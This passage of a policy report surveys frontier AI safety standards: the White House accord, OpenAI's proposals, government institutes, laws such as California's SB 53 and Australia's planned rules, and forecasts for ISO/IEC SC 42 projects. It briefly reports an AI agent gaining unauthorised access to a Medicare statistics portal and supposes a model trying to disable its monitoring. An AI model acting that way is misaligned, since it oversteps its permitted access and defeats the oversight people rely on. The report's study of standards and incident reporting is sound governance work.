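If the authority succeeds, American developers will have little need for an ISO test of dangerous capabilities. They may still want an international standard later, because foreign regulators do not have to accept a code from three American companies.

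### The White House accord

At the end of September, six developers agreed with President Trump to a separate set of commitments, the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* lists the signatories as Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. They include the two companies whose leaders had opposed the executive order.

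The accord has four points, and the White House's AI task force has since set deadlines for them. The developers are to have internal safety teams and partnerships with outside evaluators by 31 December 2026, and internal controls and independent committees to review compliance by 31 January 2027. LaCasse writes in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers* that the consequences of missing a deadline are unknown.

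These dates come before anyone has agreed what the outside evaluators should check. In *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, Stan (2026) calls the evaluators external safety auditors and the January controls control standards. The Standards Authority might accredit such auditors one day, but it may not exist when the companies hire them. ISO/IEC 42006 sets requirements for firms that audit AI management systems, not for people who judge whether a model is safe.

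Suppose one company asks its auditor to test whether a model can break into networks, and another asks its auditor only to check whether staff followed the internal safety policy. Both could announce on 31 December that they had appointed an external auditor. Without a common scope for audits, the appointments would be little help in judging which model was safer.

In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, a post for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) welcomes the accord as a path towards self-regulation but says it leaves other questions about governing frontier AI unanswered. Published audit reports would be the accord's most valuable result for the standards bodies. If six companies try six kinds of audit, a committee can compare the reports to see which methods find real problems, but it will have almost nothing to work with if the reports stay secret.

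The White House also has a voluntary framework for testing frontier models, which it finalised in August 2026 but had not released by September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). National bodies can't consider the framework while it remains secret.

### OpenAI's proposals and the Frontier Model Forum

OpenAI has supported both national and state rules. In September, *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (Lehane, 2026) set out the company's case for mandatory national safety requirements based on what a model can do. These would include common testing protocols, clear rules on reporting incidents, and alignment evaluations that a model must pass before deployment. OpenAI also backed four California bills, including one on standards for auditors, according to *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before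 it adjourns* (The Next Web, 2026).

OpenAI's international proposal, *Building standards for the next phase of AI* (2026), followed on 21 September, two days before Sam Altman addressed the UN Security Council. It has two parts: a mechanism for making national and international frontier standards complement each other, and a set of common measurements and protocols for reporting incidents. Constantin reports in *OpenAI wants the US to lead global AI standards* (2026) that the company wants the United States to lead the work, including on AI systems that improve themselves.

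Under this plan, AI safety institutes around the world would help set standards through the American centre, CAISI. Curi (2026), in *OpenAI proposes new ways to track AI misalignment risks*, adds that the incident standards would cover failures both in testing and after release. A model's attempt to disable its monitoring would then be classified under the same system whether it happened in a laboratory or in a customer's network.

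The incident rules are the part most likely to suit ISO and the IEC, since they don't depend on better ways to measure risk. The two main rivals, the United States and China, have also shown some interest. Just before OpenAI published its plan, senior officials from both countries discussed a dialogue in which each country would notify the other of AI incidents that threatened national security.

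Winning support for the plan to have CAISI coordinate the work would be harder. Governments that distrust an industry group may not trust a US government office much more, and the United States has rejected international oversight of AI. China could send its comments through SC 42, where it and the United States each have one vote.

OpenAI went further in December, proposing that developers agree on successive capability thresholds and show at each one that their safeguards are adequate before going on. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), an analysis by ai-today.org, notes that the company did not specify the threshold or how a developer would pass the check. OpenAI suggested perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, as one of several ways to judge when a model reaches a threshold. Perplexity is easy to calculate on a fixed text,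 but it doesn't show whether the model can attack a network or whether people can control it, so a committee would still need tests for those.

The Frontier Model Forum, which Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023, publishes technical reports and issue briefs on the practices of frontier developers. Its *Foundational Security Practices* recommends, for example, encrypting a model's weights in storage and in transit, and checking regularly for signs of intrusion. The weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, so anyone who steals them has the model.

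A committee could turn much of the Forum's briefs into requirements for securing models. An auditor can check "encrypt model weights in storage", but "control access to model weights" needs more detail on who may have access and who decides. The briefs don't compete with formal standards, because nobody certifies companies against them.

OpenAI has also helped to set up the Appia Foundation, a body that would depend on the formal standards. The foundation, which the Linux Foundation hosts, will turn international standards and other established frameworks into practical criteria for assessments. OpenAI's *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI* (2026) describes it as a way for outside assessors to produce evidence that other organisations can reuse. The foundation's specifications could fill in details that ISO/IEC 42001 leaves to the company, such as what an auditor should expect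 to find in a record of a model's tests.

OpenAI says in the same post that it takes part in SC 42, so it can promote its ideas in both the formal committee and the industry bodies. It can also assign its best engineers to whichever body works fastest, which will probably not be SC 42.

### Government institutes

Government institutes are better placed than companies to write rules that others will trust. They can test models but don't sell them, and some have access to secret information about weapons or cyberattacks that companies lack. CEPA's *Britain Sets AI Safety Standards* (2026) reports that ten founding members, including the United States and the European Union, launched an international network in 2024, and that Germany, Brazil, Israel and China have since set up institutes.

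The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) turned to developers' practices in October 2026. *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) covers the practices AISI considers most urgent and how it will develop them with industry and others. AISI aims to establish best practice first, which could later inform formal standards. This order is sensible because the evidence changes every few months, and developers can try a practice and drop it if it fails, without a ballot.

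In 2025 the US Commerce Department renamed its AI Safety Institute as CAISI. The centre is part of NIST, the national standards institute, which began a pilot project the same year to write "zero drafts" of standards. NIST prepares these early versions with comments from the public and then offers them to a standards organisation. The first subjects included the documentation of models and datasets, and the testing and evaluation of AI systems.

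A zero draft would save a working group time, because the experts could start by correcting a nearly complete text. The text would still have to go through the same ballots, and a country that disliked an American draft could vote against it.

NIST's drafts are the clearest example of an outside body doing work for the formal organisations instead of replacing them. However, a draft on documentation or general testing would do little about severe risks. CAISI's tests for those risks would be more useful to SC 42, but these are the tests the US government has most reason to keep secret.

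### Laws that refer to standards

California's frontier AI law mentions international standards but doesn't require anyone to follow them. Most duties in the law, Senate Bill 53, which took effect in January 2026, apply to large developers of frontier models. Each must publish a framework describing how it manages catastrophic risks and its approach to incorporating national standards, international standards and industry best practice.

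*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) uses its title to describe the law's approach. Companies design their own risk management and disclose the evidence for it, and government bodies get powers to check the companies' claims. New York and Illinois have since adopted similar laws.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* describes the company's approach to risk as informed by emerging national and international standards, including ISO/IEC 42001. A company can say this without being certified to the standard or meeting every clause.

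The law has more force when a company makes a specific promise, because a large developer can face a penalty of up to $1 million for failing to comply with its own framework. If SC 42 publishes its specification for testing generative text systems, a developer might write, "We test every frontier model in accordance with ISO/IEC TS 42119-8." California's attorney general could sue if the developer then released a model without the test. The case would be much weaker if the developer had written that the specification "informs" its testing. Lawyers will notice the difference, so most frameworks will probably use the softer wording.

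Australia plans to make more of its rules mandatory. Its government acted after an OpenAI agent gained unauthorised access to a Medicare statistics portal in June 2026. Mills (2026), in *AI Safety Obligations Mandated for Frontier Developers*, lists six obligations that the government announced on 10 November. Developers of the most sophisticated models will have to:

1. maintain security controls while they develop and deploy models
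2. identify and manage serious risks
3. submit models to independent evaluation
4. notify the government rapidly of significant incidents
5. publish their safety and security frameworks
6. update their practices as standards evolve

The Australian government expects to introduce the legislation in early 2027, along with a new regulator. It has not settled the penalties or exactly which companies the rules will cover. It calls the rules "Australian AI Standards", but they will be law rather than standards in ISO's sense.

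The sixth obligation could create more demand for international standards than anything in California's law. If the final text names ISO or IEC standards, a company that ignores a new edition could be breaking Australian law. If "standards" means only good practice, the regulator will have to decide what that is, and it may well consult AISI or the Standards Authority first because they will have more guidance on frontier models.

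The third obligation will force a choice sooner, because evaluators need a method and Australia can't wait for ISO or the IEC to publish one. Its regulator will have to write a method, adopt an existing one or let each evaluator choose. An existing method that Australia adopts could spread quickly to other countries, because governments passing similar laws would find it easier to copy Australia than to start again.

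### International statements

Diplomats have won support for standards but written hardly any text for them. On 22 September 2026, 21 countries and the European Union called for international oversight of frontier AI. The call is a useful sign of demand, and the 21 countries could come close to passing a draft in SC 42 if they all voted the same way. But such a general call doesn't commit a government to any particular test or limit.

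On 30 November Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, called for nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. The UK Prime Minister's Office (2026), in *We need to draw a line in the sand*, says that Britain will use its G20 presidency in 2027 to seek a "Manchester Compact" covering human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use.

The compact could help the formal bodies if it assigned them work. For example, asking ISO and the IEC to write an incident-reporting standard by a set date would give national bodies a reason to nominate experts. A compact containing only principles would leave the difficult decisions unresolved. The G20 includes the United States and China, so a text that all its members can sign is likely to be general.

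The ten Dumfries House Principles, from the same week, illustrate the risk. They grew out of a meeting with King Charles III, and the signatories include Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and OpenAI. The signatories promise that models will be "safe, honest and transparent by design" and that humans will remain in control. An auditor could not check these promises until someone defined a safe model. LaCasse also notes that it is unclear whether the principles bind anyone.

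The United Nations could also create work for ISO. Costa Rica's technology minister and the head of the non-profit Partnership on AI co-led discussions on safety at the UN's first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, held in Geneva in July. In *We co-led the UN’s dialogue on safe and secure AI*, Bogantes Zamora and Finlay (2026) ask the UN to build a common safety baseline from what already exists. They cite several sets of principles, along with ISO and NIST standards, which they describe as what "engineers actually build to". They also want independent tests against agreed thresholds before release, which no ISO standard yet provides for frontier models.

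### From an outside text to an international standard

ISO and the IEC have adopted outside texts before. In the early 1990s a group of British companies, including Shell, BT and Marks & Spencer, worked with their government on a code of practice for information security. BSI published it as a British standard, BS 7799, and later added a second part with requirements for certification. Both parts became international standards, and the second is now ISO/IEC 27001.

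Microsoft's file formats for Word, Excel and PowerPoint took a faster and much more contentious route. Microsoft gave them to Ecma International, an industry standards body, which approved a text of about 6,000 pages and sent it to JTC 1 under a fast-track procedure.

| Outside text | First published | International standard | Published | Time between them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BS 7799, guidance | February 1995 | ISO/IEC 17799 | December 2000 | Nearly 6 years |
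| BS 7799-2, requirements | 1998 | ISO/IEC 27001 | October 2005 | About 7 years |
| ECMA-376, Office file formats | December 2006 | ISO/IEC 29500 | November 2008 | Nearly 2 years |

The file formats failed their first ballot in September 2007. Of the P-members' counted votes, 53% were in favour, and two-thirds were needed. Of all counted votes, 26% were against, and the limit was a quarter. National bodies sent in thousands of comments. After a meeting in February 2008 to revise the text, enough countries changed their votes for it to pass, with 75% of P-members in favour and 14% of all votes against. Four national bodies then appealed, which delayed publication until November.

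If the Standards Authority published a rule in mid-2027, it would become an international standard in mid-2029 at the pace of the file formats, or in 2033 at the pace of the British guidance. Even in the two years to mid-2029, the length of task that AI can complete would grow more than 80-fold at METR's latest rate, so a test of dangerous capabilities would probably be useless by then. Rules on reporting incidents or on auditors' qualifications would stay useful for longer, and they are the parts of the authority's plan most worth submitting.

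A company also loses control of a text when it hands the text to a standards body. Countries voting on Microsoft's file formats changed them so much that Microsoft's software did not fully support the strict version of the standard until Office 2013. Frontier developers may accept this for an incident-reporting form, but they have more reason to keep control of their tests, which they will want to change every few months and which reveal what their models can do.

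## Projects under way and the earliest dates they allow

The fast routes into ISO depend on somebody submitting an outside text. Until that happens, the projects already under way are the best guide to what the IEC, ISO and ITU will publish. None of the projects on their latest public lists meets the strict reading of a safety standard for AI developers. The closest, SC 42's specification for testing generative text systems, could come out in August 2027 if everything goes well, but late 2028 or later is more likely.

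### Where to look

Three free public records show a project's progress. SC 42's page in ISO's catalogue gives each project's current stage, but not its start date. ISO, the IEC and the ITU issue a joint monthly list of new work items, which is meant to involve more people and reduce duplicate work, according to ANSI's *ISO, IEC and ITU May 2026 Listings of Work Items Published* (2026). ISO's *International Standards in process* lists each month's new committee drafts, drafts sent out for a vote, and published or withdrawn standards.

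The joint list is the best place to find deadlines. Each ISO project follows an 18-, 24- or 36-month track. In the June 2026 list, most new International Standards on the 36-month track have a limit date 24 months after registration, while Technical Specifications on that track have the full 36 months (ISO, 2026). The earlier date is presumably for reaching the Draft International Standard vote, which a Technical Specification doesn't need. The list also gives a cancellation date, one day after the limit date.

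A ".2" suffix on a project number means that the proposal or draft is in its second round, as with TS 42119-3.2, the verification and validation draft.

### How long SC 42 takes

ISO's catalogue page has no start dates, so they have to come from national bodies and trackers. *ISO/IEC 23894:2023* (AI Standards Hub, 2023), a page from a British tracker, gives the publication date of the risk management standard and what appears to be the date of its draft. The same tracker has fuller dates for ISO/IEC 42001. For ISO/IEC 42005, on impact assessment, DIN gives the start date and *ISO/IEC 42005:2025* (ISS, 2025), a page from Serbia's standards institute, gives the publication date.

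| Document | Start | Draft for vote | Published | Months from start | Months from draft |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 42005, impact assessment | August 2022 | February 2024 | May 2025 | 34 | 15 |
| ISO/IEC 42001, management system | August 2020 | November 2022 | December 2023 | 40 | 13 |
| ISO/IEC 12792, transparency | October 2021 | | November 2025 | 49 | |
| ISO/IEC 23894, risk management | | January 2022 | February 2023 | | 12 |

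The median time from start to publication is 40 months, close to the 38 that Europe needed for EN 18286. The median comes from only three documents, and their start dates may not all mark the same event. For ISO/IEC 12792, the start date is when SC 42 decided to hold a ballot on the project, a few months before the project could have been registered.

The time from draft to publication varies less, so it is more useful for prediction. The comment period on ISO/IEC 42007, the framework for designing certification schemes, ended on 3 November 2026, so the 12-week vote probably opened in August. If publication comes 12 to 15 months after the vote opened, ISO and the IEC will publish the standard between August and November 2027.

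The median is probably too optimistic for projects at an early stage, because it includes only projects that SC 42 has finished. SC 42 agreed to launch TS 42119-3 in April 2022, and 52 months later it was still a draft. The guide to implementing ISO/IEC 42001 was registered on 11 March 2025, according to ISS's *ISO/IEC AWI 42003*. In June 2026, 15 months later, ISO still listed it at the stage for newly registered projects. ISO/IEC 42007 moved much faster. It was registered on 14 November 2024, according to *ISO/IEC AWI 42007* on Genorma, a site that copies catalogue entries, and had reached the Draft International Standard stage by June 2026.

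SC 42 also has a long queue, with 49 projects in progress in June 2026. It had 43 published documents at that point, up from 32 in September 2024, a net gain of about six a year. Its actual output is somewhat higher, because the net gain doesn't count new editions that replace old ones. Even so, many of the 49 projects will take longer than 40 months unless the committee speeds up.

### What is registered now

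The 49 projects in the catalogue on 22 June 2026 were at these stages:

| Stage | Projects | Those closest to AI safety |
|---|---|---|
| Newly approved (10) | 3 | None |
| Preparation (20) | 20 | Red teaming (TS 42119-7), testing generative text systems (TS 42119-8), incident reporting (25870), reliability (TS 25570), resilience (TS 25864) |
| Committee draft (30) | 12 | Functional safety (TS 22440, three parts), risks of generative AI (TS 25568) |
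| Draft International Standard (40) | 8 | Certification schemes (42007), statistical robustness tests (24029-3), AI-enhanced nudging (25029) |
| Final approval (50) | 5 | Human oversight (42105), logging (24970), verification and validation (TS 42119-3) |
| Publication (60) | 1 | Benchmarking of quality characteristics (TR 42106) |

Nearly half of the projects had no committee draft, including both of those on probing chatbots for dangerous behaviour.

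The most promising addition is ISO/IEC 25870, "Data elements for reporting AI system incidents", which is planned as a full International Standard. Judging by the title, it will define what goes into a report, such as the system's version and the harm it caused, and leave the question of who must report to laws or contracts. That would still be useful to the companies and governments now planning incident rules. But the project had no draft in June 2026. Even if SC 42 registered it as early as mid-2025, at the median pace it would be published in late 2028.

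None of the titles in the catalogue mentions AI agents, general-purpose models or frontier models. The closest to general-purpose models is ISO/IEC 25872-1, a framework for "knowledge enhancement" of pretrained models, which sounds intended to make them more useful rather than safer. SC 42 is still adding generative AI to its 2022 terminology standard. Voting on that amendment had closed by June 2026, but the amendment had not yet been published.

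New proposals have changed little. The July list from ISO (2026) has one from SC 42, a framework for describing an AI system so that someone can assess its conformity. An auditor needs such a description to know which model and which filters a certificate covers, but the framework sets no safety requirement.

The latest joint list checked, for August 2026 and compiled on 4 September, shows no new proposal from SC 42, the AI committee (ISO, 2026). The IEC's own proposals are on subjects such as fuses and fibre-optic connectors. The only new ISO proposal about trusting agents was a "Governance Framework for Managing Agent Trustworthiness", on which ISO's blockchain committee was due to finish voting on 30 October.

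The ITU was further ahead on agents and foundation models. On 29 August it approved Recommendations F.748.93, on how AI agents from different makers work together, and F.748.85, on assessment criteria for foundation models that handle images. F.748.85 could meet the middle reading if its criteria include safety, but its title doesn't mention safety. Neither title suggests rules on severe risks, so neither Recommendation is likely to meet the strict reading.

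### Faster routes and what they cost

SC 42 has chosen to develop all four current parts of its testing series as Technical Specifications. This avoids a full vote, but if the committee later wants to turn a part into an International Standard, it will have to hold the votes it skipped.

A publicly available specification (PAS) is even easier to approve, because it needs only a simple majority of the committee's participating members. With 40 votes counted, 11 against would defeat a Draft International Standard, but a PAS could pass with 19 against. A standard for frontier models that nearly half the members had opposed would not have much influence in those members' countries. A PAS lasts six years at most, after which the committee must convert or withdraw it. This limit matters little for a test of AI models, which would be obsolete long before then.

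JTC 1's fast track lets a finished standard from outside the committee start at the Draft International Standard vote, skipping the proposal, working draft and committee draft stages, which usually take most of the time. But experts from other countries then see the text only when it is nearly too late to change it, as happened with Microsoft's file formats.

ISO can also hold an open workshop and publish the result as an International Workshop Agreement. The participants approve the text themselves, without a ballot of national bodies, so an AI company could send its own engineers. New agreements are still being started, and the August list includes one on calculating emissions from transport. Because ISO would be the publisher, an agreement that set requirements for frontier developers on severe risks could meet the strict reading, perhaps within a year or so. But it would represent only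 the workshop's participants, and a workshop dominated by three American companies would face the same complaint as those companies' planned authority.

The ITU has the quickest final stage. Its August list gives July 2026 as the expected month for the study group to consent to the text on agents, and approval followed on 29 August. ISO and the IEC took 12 to 15 months over the equivalent stage for the documents in the table of durations. A rule on releasing frontier models would probably take the ITU's slower approval route, so the ITU's speed would help less there.

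AI could shorten the work. In June 2026, ISO and the IEC released version 2.0 of their guidance on using AI in technical committees. According to ANSI's *ISO and IEC Publish Updated Guidance on the Use of AI* (2026), the guidance describes acceptable uses for three groups of tools: those that individuals choose, those that national members license, and those that ISO and the IEC license. It also covers confidentiality and intellectual property, which matter because committee drafts aren't public.

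After registration, the comment period, the two votes and publication take 32 weeks by default, or a little over seven months. The other 33 months of a 40-month project go to drafting, meetings, settling comments and waiting. An AI model could write a first draft in an afternoon and sort a thousand comments overnight, but experts would still have to read what it wrote, and China and the United States would still have to agree on any limit. A committee that used AI well might save a year on an uncontroversial text, and probably much less on a contentious one.

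### Three dated examples

ISO and the IEC began work on TS 42119-8, a technical specification for testing generative text systems, on 12 September 2025. If SC 42 circulates a committee draft on 4 January 2027, the eight-week comment period will end on 1 March. If the working group then settles the comments in two months, the eight-week vote can run from May to late June, and ISO and the IEC can publish in early August 2027.

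That would be quick, because a group rarely settles comments on a new subject in two months. If the project is on the 36-month track, its deadline is September 2028. If it takes as long as TS 42119-3 already has, it will appear in January 2030 at the earliest.

Suppose a national body proposes a full International Standard for testing whether frontier models can carry out cyberattacks, and the ballot opens on 11 January 2027. ISO/IEC 42007 was registered about four and a half months after its own ballot opened. At the same speed, SC 42 would register the new project in late May 2027. A rougher idea might need preliminary work first. ISO listed a project on text collections for language systems as preliminary in October 2025 (ISO, 2025), and SC 42 had registered it by June 2026.

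On the 36-month track, the cyberattack standard would have to reach its final vote by late May 2030. The vote and publication take another 12 weeks, so it would come out in August 2030, or August 2031 with the longest extension. If it moved as fast as ISO/IEC 42005 did, it would be ready in March 2030.

SC 42 could choose a shorter track, as JTC 1's cloud computing subcommittee did in June 2026 when it put a project on cloud support for AI services on the 24-month track. The same track would bring the cyberattack standard forward to August 2029, if the experts could agree on a test in time.

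*An industry text on the fast track.* Suppose the planned Standards Authority publishes rules on reporting serious incidents in June 2027, and ANSI submits them to JTC 1 on 1 September. The 12-week vote ends on 24 November. If the text passes and needs no technical changes, ISO and the IEC can publish it in early January 2028. If it needs technical changes that take two months, a final six-week vote follows and publication moves to April 2028. If the text took as long as Microsoft's file formats did, it would be published in May 2029.

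| Example | Fast | Middle | Slow | Reading it could meet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TS 42119-8, already registered | August 2027 | September 2028 | January 2030 or later | Middle |
| Cyberattack test, proposed January 2027 | March 2030 | August 2030 | August 2031 | Strict |
| Incident rules, submitted September 2027 | January 2028 | April 2028 | May 2029 | Strict, if they require reports on severe risks |

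The incident rules come out before the cyberattack test, even though the test was proposed eight months earlier, because the industry body has already drafted the rules. Their dates are the least certain of the three, since the authority doesn't exist yet and might never submit anything. STREAM, the existing standard on disclosing evaluations for chemical and biological weapons, could in principle start sooner, but somebody would have to turn it into requirements and find a national body to sponsor it.

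### Signals that should change the estimate

| Signal | Where it would appear | Effect on the dates |
|---|---|---|
| SC 42 circulates a committee draft of TS 42119-8 | *International Standards in process* | January 2027 keeps August possible; each month of delay adds about a month |
| The draft's number gains a ".2" | ISO's catalogue | Later, perhaps by a year |
| SC 42 votes on a proposal about frontier models | Joint monthly list | Starts the clock on a standard that could meet the strict reading |
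| The proposal is on the 24-month track | Joint monthly list | A year earlier than on the 36-month track |
| A national body submits a finished outside text | *International Standards in process* | Possibly two years earlier |
| "Requirements" in a project's scope becomes "guidance" | ISO's catalogue | Sooner, but the document no longer counts |

The one-year estimate for a second round is based on TS 42119-3, which was still unpublished ten months after its first final draft went back to the committee.

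A project may well speed up when it changes from setting requirements to giving guidance, which is easy to mistake for good news. It therefore helps to check the scope of TS 42119-8 as well as its stage.

Laws and diplomatic statements, such as Australia's planned legislation and the Manchester Compact, warrant a smaller adjustment unless they name a standard or a date. Even then, they would probably do more to help a project start than to help it finish on time.

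An earlier hint could come from JTC 1, which decided at its May 2026 meeting to survey its national bodies and groups about future subjects for standards (JTC 1, 2026). The survey ran from 29 June to 21 August. A new study group on frontier models or agents would suggest that members had asked for one.

If no SC 42 proposal on frontier models has gone to ballot by July 2027, a full International Standard on the 36-month track is unlikely to appear before early 2031.
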